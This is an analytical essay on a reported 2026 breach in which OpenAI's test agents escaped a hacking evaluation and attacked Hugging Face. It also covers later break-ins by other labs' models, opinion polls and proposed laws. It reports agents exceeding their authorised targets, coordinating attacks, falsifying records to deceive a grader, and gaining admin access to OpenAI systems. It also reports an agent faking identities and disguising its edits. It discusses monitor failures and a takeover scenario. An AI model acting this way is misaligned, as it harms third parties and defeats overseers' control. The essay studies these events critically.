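Nate Soares told the Associated Press that people should take the breach "as a warning shot to not make them smarter", which he thought would probably require global collaboration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a former British official, called it a "quintessential warning shot". Common Dreams reports that he wanted regulation of the most powerful models, especially those that companies use internally. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI compared such models to biological weapons and renewed the group's call for an international ban on superintelligence, according to Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026).

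In August OpenAI also called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It kept building more powerful models, with stricter monitoring. People who use the phrase agree that something worse could follow, but they differ on what to do about it.

METR's findings support much of this reading. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, whereas the spies who used Claude in 2025 chose their own targets. The agents' instructions allowed only one way of solving each puzzle, and many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server," one wrote. Another acknowledged the same problem but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Over 90% of the agents that had already been on the message board for some hours joined in. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting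 a human, and none that alerted one.

OpenAI's findings bear on whether the cause will last. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems they should not have been probing and sent each other unauthorised messages. Training had then rewarded some of the probing. These findings support the advocates' view that the cause lies in training, because the tendency had been growing for weeks before anyone gave the model ExploitGym.

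The findings also answer part of Buck Shlegeris's doubt about whether the models had received any alignment training. METR understood that the research model was not one of the versions that companies train only to be helpful, without teaching them to refuse harmful requests, but OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from the published report. Some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been through the preparation that OpenAI gives a public product, also took part.

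In July, Scott Alexander had asked in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* whether the AI would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been easier, and whether a smarter version would have covered its tracks. METR's report partly answers both questions. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). The agents seem to have objected less to the break-in. Agents falsified parts of their own records in at least 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small trials aimed at deceiving the automated grader. Agents rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people, though METR could not rule out subtler falsification.

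Some of the agents' conduct was reassuring. A few refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical", and another limited its actions to avoid serious damage. These refusals did not stop the other agents, but good behaviour that was not specifically trained should count slightly against the gravest theories.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, drew a much bolder conclusion in a personal essay, writing that the breach felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. She expects that within six months agents will be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group could weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually gain control of its research.

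Her scenario is coherent, and she had seen more of the evidence than almost anyone. But nobody has a way to measure what counts as half of a takeover. The agents cooperated to pass an exam, and the investigation did not cover whether they would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances. *Is AI getting out of control?* (Chua, 2026) quotes a more modest claim by Dario Amodei, that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. That is plausible, since stolen access to a hospital or a power grid would allow more damage than stolen access to datasets. But it doesn't show that later models will be similarly misaligned, which depends partly on whether OpenAI's changes to training work.

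Bearman asked what more evidence anyone needed that catastrophic risk was "a real and present danger to us all". People would need evidence of a danger on that scale. His proposal to regulate models inside companies doesn't depend on such evidence, because the breach happened inside a company and harmed somebody outside it.

### The breach as carelessness

Kate Klonick, who teaches law at St. John's University in New York, thinks the evidence shows ordinary firms cutting corners. In her account, OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed another company to harm. She quotes Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, calling the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". According to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that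 talk of an AI acting on its own shifts some of the blame away from the company, when people had decided to switch the safeguards off.

The computer scientist Cal Newport went further, writing that there was no rogue agent and no surprising new capability, because such test systems are meant to get around restrictions and break into servers. He thought the real story was OpenAI's sloppiness. He cited *Financial Times* reporting that the company had used increasingly aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic, that it had received warnings about a "breakaway hacking incident", and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened.

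OpenAI's August report says the company had seen early signs in late May. When the agents caused an outage in July, the people who handled it did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They repaired the damaged system, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. OpenAI already had software that reads models' reasoning and raises an alarm, but had not connected it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

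These admissions are easier to believe because they go against OpenAI's interest. An anonymous employee had already told Booth that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). The day before it admitted the breach, OpenAI disclosed that it had shut down another internal system that escaped its test environment.

Klonick's closing claim that the models escaped "because someone left the door open" is a little too simple. OpenAI says that it had tested the environment and that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, so there was a barrier, but a weak one. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, used to audit the safety of systems in nuclear plants. She told Booth that OpenAI's environment had never been truly sealed, whereas nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the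 internet. OpenAI could have chosen a stronger barrier, and its staff had seen agents get past the existing one.

Newport's claim that nothing surprising happened has held up poorly. He wrote it before METR's report came out, and he pictured a single program carrying out one quirky plan from an unpredictable language model. Unpredictability might explain one agent's strange idea, but it doesn't explain well why hundreds of agents converged on the same attack and divided up the work. OpenAI believes they cooperated because it had trained agents to work in teams. That cause is not mysterious, but it is a property of the models that a more careful test environment would not have changed.

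Newport is right that an agent in a hacking test will hack. But the test assigned each agent one target and one permitted method, and breaching Hugging Face fell outside both.

### The breach as an advertisement

OpenAI's July 21 announcement, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", annoyed people who had no particular view about AI risk. In it, OpenAI (2026) called the breach "unprecedented", credited its models with "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and said Hugging Face had joined a programme that gives defenders access to those models.

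Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow for *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the announcement was publicity first and an apology second. He wrote that if he had committed "felony computer hacking", lawyers rather than marketers would have drafted his press release. Heather Ceylan, the security chief of the software company Box, said that both companies came out looking great. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the company has always stressed the danger of its models, and that investors hear this as "a story of how powerful their language models are".

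None of them said that OpenAI had invented or arranged the breach, and Hutchins also called the company "completely reckless". Some social media users did treat the breach as a marketing pitch. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the technology journalist Casey Newton called that idea "ridiculous" because OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had hacked one of its partners, and the company had not noticed for days. He accepted that OpenAI might gain from presenting a security failure as proof of power, but doubted that this could outweigh the damage of looking unable to control its product. Newton discloses in the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

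Newton had the stronger case even in July, because Hugging Face had made the attack public first. A discovery in September weakened the stunt theory further. Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, in May and that the attack had not been disclosed. Given the similar delay over the German wiki, OpenAI appears to have let embarrassing incidents stay quiet, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted publicity from them.

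The milder complaint, that OpenAI described its failure flatteringly, is well supported. OpenAI said in its July announcement that the test ran in a "highly isolated environment". Readers learned only in August that agents had been getting around its restrictions since May. Without that detail, the escape sounded like a feat that only extraordinary models could manage, rather than something a more attentive company would have stopped.

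### Criti-hype and the choice of laws

Klonick describes the reaction to the breach as "criti-hype", a term the historian of technology Lee Vinsel uses for criticism that takes an industry's boasts at face value. A critic who warns that a product is terrifyingly powerful, for example, repeats the industry's own claim. After the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!", while Miotti drew lessons about superintelligence. Delangue was delighted and Miotti was alarmed, but Klonick thinks both treated the models' abilities as the main fact.

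The concept is useful for spotting claims that have spread unchecked, but it can't show whether a particular claim is true, because a boast can be accurate. In July, an advocate who said that the agents had acted without orders was relying heavily on OpenAI's word. By September, the same advocate could cite METR, which took no payment from OpenAI for the work but did accept free use of the company's models worth about $400,000. METR's work supported the claim that the agents had acted without orders, but gave less support to OpenAI's account of their motive.

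Klonick's larger concern is that misunderstanding the breach will lead to bad laws. People who think the problem is a machine too powerful to contain will naturally want a switch to turn it off, and two members of Congress proposed one the day after OpenAI's disclosure. She argues that a switch would not have addressed what went wrong, because no outsider oversaw the test, no law required the company to disclose the incident, and it was unclear who would pay for the harm. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, security standards for those tests, and liability for harm to third parties. She also warns that bad rules are hard to remove once companies have built their compliance around them, citing website cookie notices as an example.

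The facts support her on the switch. Simon Blanchette of McGill University pointed out that a developer must first detect that a system has escaped (McGill's *OpenAI safety test exposes gaps in AI governance* (2026)). OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents on July 11, but it didn't know what they were doing.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, is also right that no existing policy on frontier models would have required anyone to tell the public or the government about the breach (Fortune, 2026). According to Booth, the new state laws in California and New York require companies to report only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

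Klonick's claim that fear of catastrophe "systematically" favours the wrong responses is harder to defend. As she writes in her summary, the bill she criticises would also require companies to report safety incidents. Bearman wanted rules for the internal models that most laws miss. Gary Marcus thought the breach should be a wake-up call and favoured slowing down or pausing, but the only remedy he expected to work was holding companies liable, which is on Klonick's list. The charge fits Miotti and Soares better, because OpenAI's agents were not superintelligent and a ban on superintelligence would not have changed this test.

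A deeper disagreement is over how long better containment will be enough. Klonick wants Congress to "regulate the door", which assumes that companies can build containment that works. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said it was impossible to patch everything that "a creative AI can do". Khlaaf's comparison with nuclear plants suggests that the industry has hardly tried to contain its models. Her point seems stronger for the models of 2026, because cheap and familiar measures would have caught these agents. If later models also escape serious containment, audits and liability will still be useful but not sufficient.

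### Could both be true?

OpenAI could have been careless and the system could also have done something nobody wanted, though people arguing about the breach that summer often assumed that only one was true. The company's decisions bear on why the agents could reach Hugging Face, but why they attacked once they could is a question about their training.

Removing either cause would probably have prevented the breach. With working alarms, OpenAI could have stopped the agents early, though its models would still have been inclined to cheat on a large scale. If the models had given up on impossible puzzles, the same weak environment would have held, because no agent would have been trying to leave. The weakness of the environment is therefore not evidence that the models were safe, and OpenAI is still responsible for the breach despite how they behaved.

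Several observers made the same point at the time. Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, described a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure" in addition to the misalignment. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, blamed both models that pursue a goal by any available means and a competitive market that gives companies little reason to restrain those models (NYU's *What Went Wrong*). Newton wrote that companies are responsible for their models but do not fully control them.

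A later OpenAI experiment complicates the division. OpenAI ran models in ExploitGym with the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally runs with, and found that their tendency to compromise other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. Some of the behavior that seemed to reflect the models' character therefore resulted from how OpenAI had set up the original test. This supports the charge of carelessness, because a much safer setup was available. But the finding is also convenient for OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT and designed the experiment after the breach.

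Even taken at face value, a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If it applied evenly to the roughly 700 attackers, about seven would remain. In July a single agent started the message board the others used, and one agent's discovery drew in hundreds more. A few badly behaved agents can matter a great deal when tens of thousands are running and can recruit each other.

Critics such as Cools and Khlaaf worry that talk of misaligned models lets companies escape blame. Khlaaf told the AI Now Institute's interviewer that it was "a convenient framing" for OpenAI. Companies may well try this excuse, but it is weak, because a company that knows its models sometimes attack things they were told to leave alone has a stronger duty to contain them. By early July, OpenAI had reason to know that its models did this.

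### What the word "rogue" adds

The dispute over "rogue" has lasted longer than most of the others, partly because people use the word for at least three things.

For some people, "going rogue" means rebellion or malice. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, meant this when he said the agent had "not gone rogue", because someone had asked it to do something and it had cheated (Scientific American, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). In that sense, he is right. The transcripts show agents trying to pass a test and help their peers, and nothing in METR's report suggests hatred of people or a wish to be free.

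Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the same magazine that the agent was "definitely rogue" in the sense that its behaviour was clearly unintended. He added that breaking into another firm was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods. METR found that the agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits, which supports his view.

The economist Samuel Hammond reserves the word "rogue" for a system that has escaped its developer's servers and is acting to evade human control. Alexander accepted the distinction and treated the breach as mere misbehaviour. The August reports make that classification less clear. The agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, but scarcely reasoned about the people behind them. After losing access to Hugging Face, some broke into OpenAI's own research systems, and by July 19 they had administrator access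 to part of them. This second intrusion bears most directly on whether the agents were rogue in Hammond's sense, but METR's agreement did not cover it and OpenAI has published relatively little about it.

Khlaaf argues that the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control" lead people to confuse autonomy with a badly chosen reward on a task the AI "was directed and given access to do". She is probably right about the reward, but nobody had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face or given them access to it. Alexander answers this kind of objection by saying that misalignment was always going to look like obedience. In the best-known thought experiment on the subject, an AI follows an instruction to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole world into paperclips.

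Her objection to "loss of control" is stronger. Hobbhahn used the term in Fortune (2026) because no human was in the loop, nobody had intended the attack and it caused real harm. But if loss of control means that people cannot stop a system, the breach does not qualify, because Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and OpenAI began shutting down the runs once it knew about them. OpenAI had control but failed to use it for eight days, which is alarming in a different way.

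"Rogue" therefore adds little information. It is more exact to say that the agents attacked a company their instructions did not permit them to attack. The word also suggests rebellion, which the evidence contradicts.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Three of OpenAI's competitors also reported break-ins over the rest of the summer, so OpenAI's particular failings are not the simplest explanation.

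Anthropic disclosed its four incidents between July 30 and September 9. It judged its models' conduct misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in any of the incidents. The misalignment judgement is more credible because blaming only the faulty test set-up would have been more convenient for Anthropic.

In August, CNN reported a similar case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* followed in The Indian Express in September. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

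Anthropic's four cases involved no concealment, but another incident from the period did. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its own tests had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Moody recounts that the agent invented several identities to win over the code's reviewer, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. That goes further than anything METR found at OpenAI, where the agents' deceptions were aimed mostly at a grading program.

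These disclosures count against the idea that OpenAI was uniquely reckless. The four developers train their models separately, and a fault in one company's test environment can't explain a break-in by another company's model. The disclosures also make the advertising theory less plausible, because a company gains little from a boast that every competitor can make, and Anthropic's account of misreading its own test set-up was unflattering.

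These break-ins most strengthen a limited version of the warning-shot reading, that current training methods tend to produce agents that will break rules they understand, or ignore signs that they should stop, to finish a task. Other evidence also supports this reading. According to Newton, the UK institute found that every model in a recent hacking evaluation tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that no laboratory had "a robust solution" and that his company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

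They also strengthen the charge of carelessness, but extend it across the industry. Four leading developers ran tests in which a model could reach someone else's computers. That makes it harder to justify leaving secure testing to each company's discretion, and supports Klonick's case for common standards and outside audits.

The cases give less support to Soares's and Miotti's larger conclusions. All four companies' models broke in during tests, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's had instructions to hack something. An agent that attacks the wrong target in a hacking exercise has departed less from its assigned task than one that starts hacking while doing bookkeeping. More break-ins during such exercises would confirm a tendency already well established. A comparable attack by an agent doing ordinary work, with its usual safeguards on, would be much stronger evidence that the danger extends beyond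 tests.

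## Whether citing incidents persuades the public and lawmakers

An incident may change minds or laws even if it is weak evidence of catastrophe, and good documentation does not guarantee that it will. Advocates who cite incidents usually assume that people unmoved by an argument about superintelligence will respond to something that has already happened. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, describes an extreme version of this hope as a "fantasy" in which AI causes some small disasters before the big one, the public sees that the advocates were right, and people do what they suggest. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI's American branch, so she is criticising her own side.

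Advocates hope that people will hear about an incident and discuss it, that they will come to think a catastrophe more likely, and that a government or company will then act differently. Any of these can happen without the others.

### Attention without priority

Attention is the easiest response to get, as the retitled video about Anthropic's blackmail tests showed. After OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, journalists also connected other AI news to it. A week later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter about the pace of AI research. They did not mention the breach, but ABC7 described them in a caption in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) as calling for a slowdown "after extensive OpenAI security incident".

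People can believe in a danger without treating it as important. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran about six weeks before the breach. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, did not rank AI that highly.

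Helplessness may explain part of the gap. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up the *Terminator* films when the Associated Press interviewed him about AI in October. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. He worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job.

People like these already think AI is dangerous, so to have much effect on them, another incident would have to make the danger seem urgent or show them something they could do about it. Asking the same voters again about their top issues would show whether the summer's incidents did that.

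### What the autumn polls found

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026), one of three national polls released within three weeks of each other, reported that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. It also reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

On September 30, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the results of a national survey of adults. Among respondents, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. While 30% wanted American companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 47% wanted them to slow down. Most respondents (86%) supported independent safety standards, even if they slowed development.

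Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports the third poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

Earlier polls had found similarly large majorities. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported Quinnipiac's results from March. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered an Economist/YouGov poll from May. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for regulation, published its own survey the previous October.

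| Opinion | Before the breach | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% in April 2025 and 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac) | 53% in September 2026 (Quinnipiac) |
| AI is moving or developing too fast | 71% in May 2026 (Economist/YouGov) | 64% in October 2026 (AP-NORC) |
| AI development should slow down or stop | Nearly three-quarters in October 2025 supported slow, heavily regulated development (Future of Life Institute) | 77% in September 2026 (Quinnipiac) |

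Only the first row compares answers to the same pollster's question. The share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year before March 2026, then stayed about the same over the six months that included the breach.

The other rows are less reliable because different pollsters ask different questions. For example, AIPI (2026), an advocacy institute that also runs polls, found in June that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. In October, AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. The results probably differ because the polls measured different worries, not because the age pattern reversed in four months.

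A longer series comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said yes rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% in the summer of 2023. It then stayed nearly flat, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, over a period that included Adam Raine's death, the blackmail tests and the espionage campaign that used Claude. These cases may have affected particular audiences, but they did not noticeably change the overall share.

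Pew's question is about daily life, so the answers could fail to reflect a growing fear of catastrophe. YouGov found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose during 2025. People can evidently become more afraid of extinction while their general opinion of AI stays about the same.

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll followed two months of news about agents attacking companies without orders. Advocates who cite such attacks as evidence of misalignment are therefore addressing a public that worries more about people misusing AI. The 33% is still a sizeable minority, but we would need an earlier poll with the same question to tell whether it had grown.

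### Why the polls cannot isolate the incidents

Even a clear rise in fear would be hard to attribute to incidents. In the ten weeks between OpenAI's disclosure and the release of Quinnipiac's poll, three other developers disclosed break-ins, AI company employees published their letter, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for more caution. Someone who told Quinnipiac that AI might threaten human survival could have been thinking of the Hugging Face incident, a chief executive on the news, or both. The executives may also have been reacting to the incidents, and if so, their warnings were one way the incidents reached the public.

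People also disliked AI for other reasons. Data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections, and many people feared for their jobs. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 30% of Americans said they were angry about AI in August, up from 19% in late 2024. The breach can account for only the last few weeks of that nearly two-year increase.

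Pollsters could compare people who had heard of the breach with people who had not, but the two groups would differ in other ways. For example, people who follow AI news probably had stronger opinions to begin with. Isolating an incident's effect on opinion requires an experiment in which researchers decide who hears about it.

### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) comes closest to directly testing an advocate's message. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

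Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys with the same questions before and after. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies went largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven probability ranges, such as 40–60%.

Kestin and Soares report that the median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change sound bigger than it was. The median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, and this counted as a 20-point rise because the ranges in the middle of the scale were 20 points wide. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

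Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to show a pattern.

Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. The ratio compares how likely the 35 changed answers would be if the true rate of upward changes matched the observed rate with how likely they would be if changes were equally likely in either direction. This is good evidence that the upward shift was not chance, but it doesn't show what caused the shift. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey, and there was no control group that heard a different talk.

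The audience was also unusual, because attendees had chosen to come to a talk about human extinction and their median answer was already around 50%. AI researchers who were asked a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median answer of 5%. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits. Nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

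The talk presented an argument rather than a series of incidents, so the survey cannot show whether incidents persuade people. If anything, it is weak evidence that abstract argument can. The randomised experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also support this, because reading a few headlines about extinction modestly raised people's belief that AI could cause it.

### What disasters do for climate messages

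A direct test would randomly assign people to read an account of an incident, an abstract argument about AI risk, or neither. Researchers have run related experiments on climate change, telling only some readers that it contributed to a natural disaster.

In *Climate Change and Disasters* (2016), the psychologists Daniel Chapman and Brian Lickel had people read an article about a famine that followed a drought, which only some versions blamed on climate change. Climate change sceptics who read those versions gave more justifications for not helping the victims. *Unintended Effects of Emphasizing the Role of Climate Change in Recent Natural Disasters* (2019), by Graham Dixon, Olivia Bullock and Dinah Adams, also found resistance among sceptics.

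If AI incidents work the same way, tying a sympathetic story to a disputed larger claim could put off the people an advocate most wants to reach. Someone who feels sorry for the Raines might become less sympathetic if told that Adam's death foreshadows human extinction.

The comparison has limits. A drought might have happened without climate change, whereas nobody disputes that AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Americans have also argued about climate change along party lines for decades. AI is less partisan so far, but AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. If the parties move further apart, this kind of resistance will become more likely.

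### Bills that were already written

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI revealed its part in the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. In their announcement, they cited the breach and said that the danger from advanced AI "is no longer theoretical", according to CFO Dive.

The Hugging Face breach gave sponsors of AI bills a better argument for laws they already wanted. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the bill's posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. Moran's separate proposal for compulsory incident reports, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is dated June 23 in draft. A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set national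 rules for the most advanced developers, grew out of a June draft.

The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. After certain incidents, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes praise from the heads of two AI safety groups, one of whom called the bill a "commonsense safeguard".

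The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) might not have covered the breach itself, as TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* noted. The draft text covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. A lawyer might argue that the exemption ended when they escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". The bill also applies only to systems that a company makes available to others, and most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased model.

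The exemption is reasonable because developers need to provoke bad behaviour in tests, and they would do so less if each result could bring an emergency order. But the sponsors are citing an incident that their bill may not cover. An amendment could fix this by covering any system that attacks someone outside the test.

### Letters, executives and the White House

In their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not demand that anyone use it immediately, which was less than some headlines suggested. The letter had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it on July 28 in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and it later reached 1,171.

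The signatories' stated reason was that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed, as did Summer Yue, the Meta employee whose agent had deleted her emails. Some people may have signed because of the breach, but the stated reason did not depend on it.

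Amodei wrote in a September essay that the pace of development needed to slow. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same month that his company would welcome safety requirements for the most advanced laboratories, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Senators held their "Rogue AI" hearing that month, and METR's president testified.

President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Citing an incident at an American company does not answer that objection, because the incident doesn't show what China would do while American companies waited. Advocates would have to show that China would slow down too and that each country could check on the other, or that the danger is great enough to justify the United States slowing down alone. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought that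 either party had an advantage on the issue, so he may have little to fear from voters on this point.

ControlAI tries to persuade lawmakers in private meetings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (May 2025), the group's Leticia García Martínez wrote that it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians and that few of them knew much about the subject. The count is self-reported and doesn't show how many lawmakers were persuaded, but it suggests that advocates could get meetings with politicians well before the breach.

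### What had become law by December

The summer's incidents had not produced any federal law by December 2026. On November 30 the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted to pass it before the Congress ended in January, when he would join the House Democratic leadership. The FRONTIER Act was stalled over whether it should override state laws. One of its sponsors had proposed letting stricter state laws stand but had not published the new text.

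An August 2026 op-ed on Congressman Ted Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch*, called the break-ins "warning shots" and noted that California, New York and Illinois had already passed laws on AI oversight. The op-ed came out only 16 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach can hardly have prompted those laws.

The most forceful federal action of the summer also came before the breach. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models. Anthropic said the department had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls, Roll Call reported. Officials were able to act within weeks on a finding about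 possible misuse because they already had the legal power, whereas Lieu and Moran had to ask Congress for a new one.

AI companies also changed their practices without waiting for a law. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape or exploit a test environment, according to the International Bar Association. OpenAI promised more isolated test environments. These changes address the failure that occurred, but the companies can reverse them.

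### When a warning shot works

Advocates have argued on internet forums for years about what makes a warning shot effective. One condition they often cite is that people must quickly recognise that AI caused the harm. Elmore imagines a misaligned AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most of the public has lost interest. An AI-assisted pandemic could be even harder to trace, since scientists still have not settled where COVID-19 came from.

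The Hugging Face breach fit this condition well, because OpenAI identified its own models as responsible within five days of Hugging Face's announcement. People then disagreed about whether the models or the company's carelessness had caused the breach, and OpenAI's admission of responsibility could not settle that question.

The harm must also turn people against building more powerful AI, but it may do the opposite. After a cyberattack, companies want better defences, which AI developers sell. Anthropic and OpenAI both promoted AI for defence after attacks that involved their own models. Even a disaster that everyone notices can push policy in a direction nobody planned. A commenter on Elmore's post quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that COVID-19, which he called a synthetic pathogen disaster, had left roughly half of the United States unwilling to take vaccines.

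A policy should be ready before an incident happens. Another commenter, Agustín Covarrubias, pointed to the political scientist Thomas Birkland's work on "focusing events", sudden harmful events that push an issue up the political agenda. Lawmakers under pressure tend to turn to whatever proposal already exists. The Kill Switch Act fits this pattern, since its sponsors had a draft ready when the news broke. It also shows that a bill written before an incident may not fit what happened.

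Elmore places the most emphasis on preparing the audience. In her model, a warning shot works when people already know that such an event would confirm that AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly, and see what to do next. She gives her own response to ChatGPT as an example. She had thought about what it would mean if a computer could hold a conversation, and when ChatGPT did, she left her job in another field and became a campaigner.

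This seems to conflict with the rule that people should change their beliefs very little when they see evidence they expected. Scott Alexander was well prepared for the breach and learned almost nothing from it. But Elmore had not expected a machine to talk so soon. A warning shot works best on people who know what the event would mean but still think it unlikely. There are probably few such people at any one time.

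The Harvard survey is a small piece of evidence against Elmore's view, because the people who knew most about AI risk changed their estimates least. She could reply that the survey measured belief, while preparation mainly affects whether people act. Her theory is also hard to test, since advocates can blame any failed warning shot on poor preparation. A fairer test would record what people knew before an incident and check who wrote to a legislator or joined a campaign afterwards.

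The essayist Gwern, quoted in the same comments, thinks the idea of a warning shot is circular, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People promise to take a risk seriously once an event convinces them to, but the early events are always small enough to dismiss as bugs. For example, the Bing chatbot's threats in 2023 frightened some people but amused many more.

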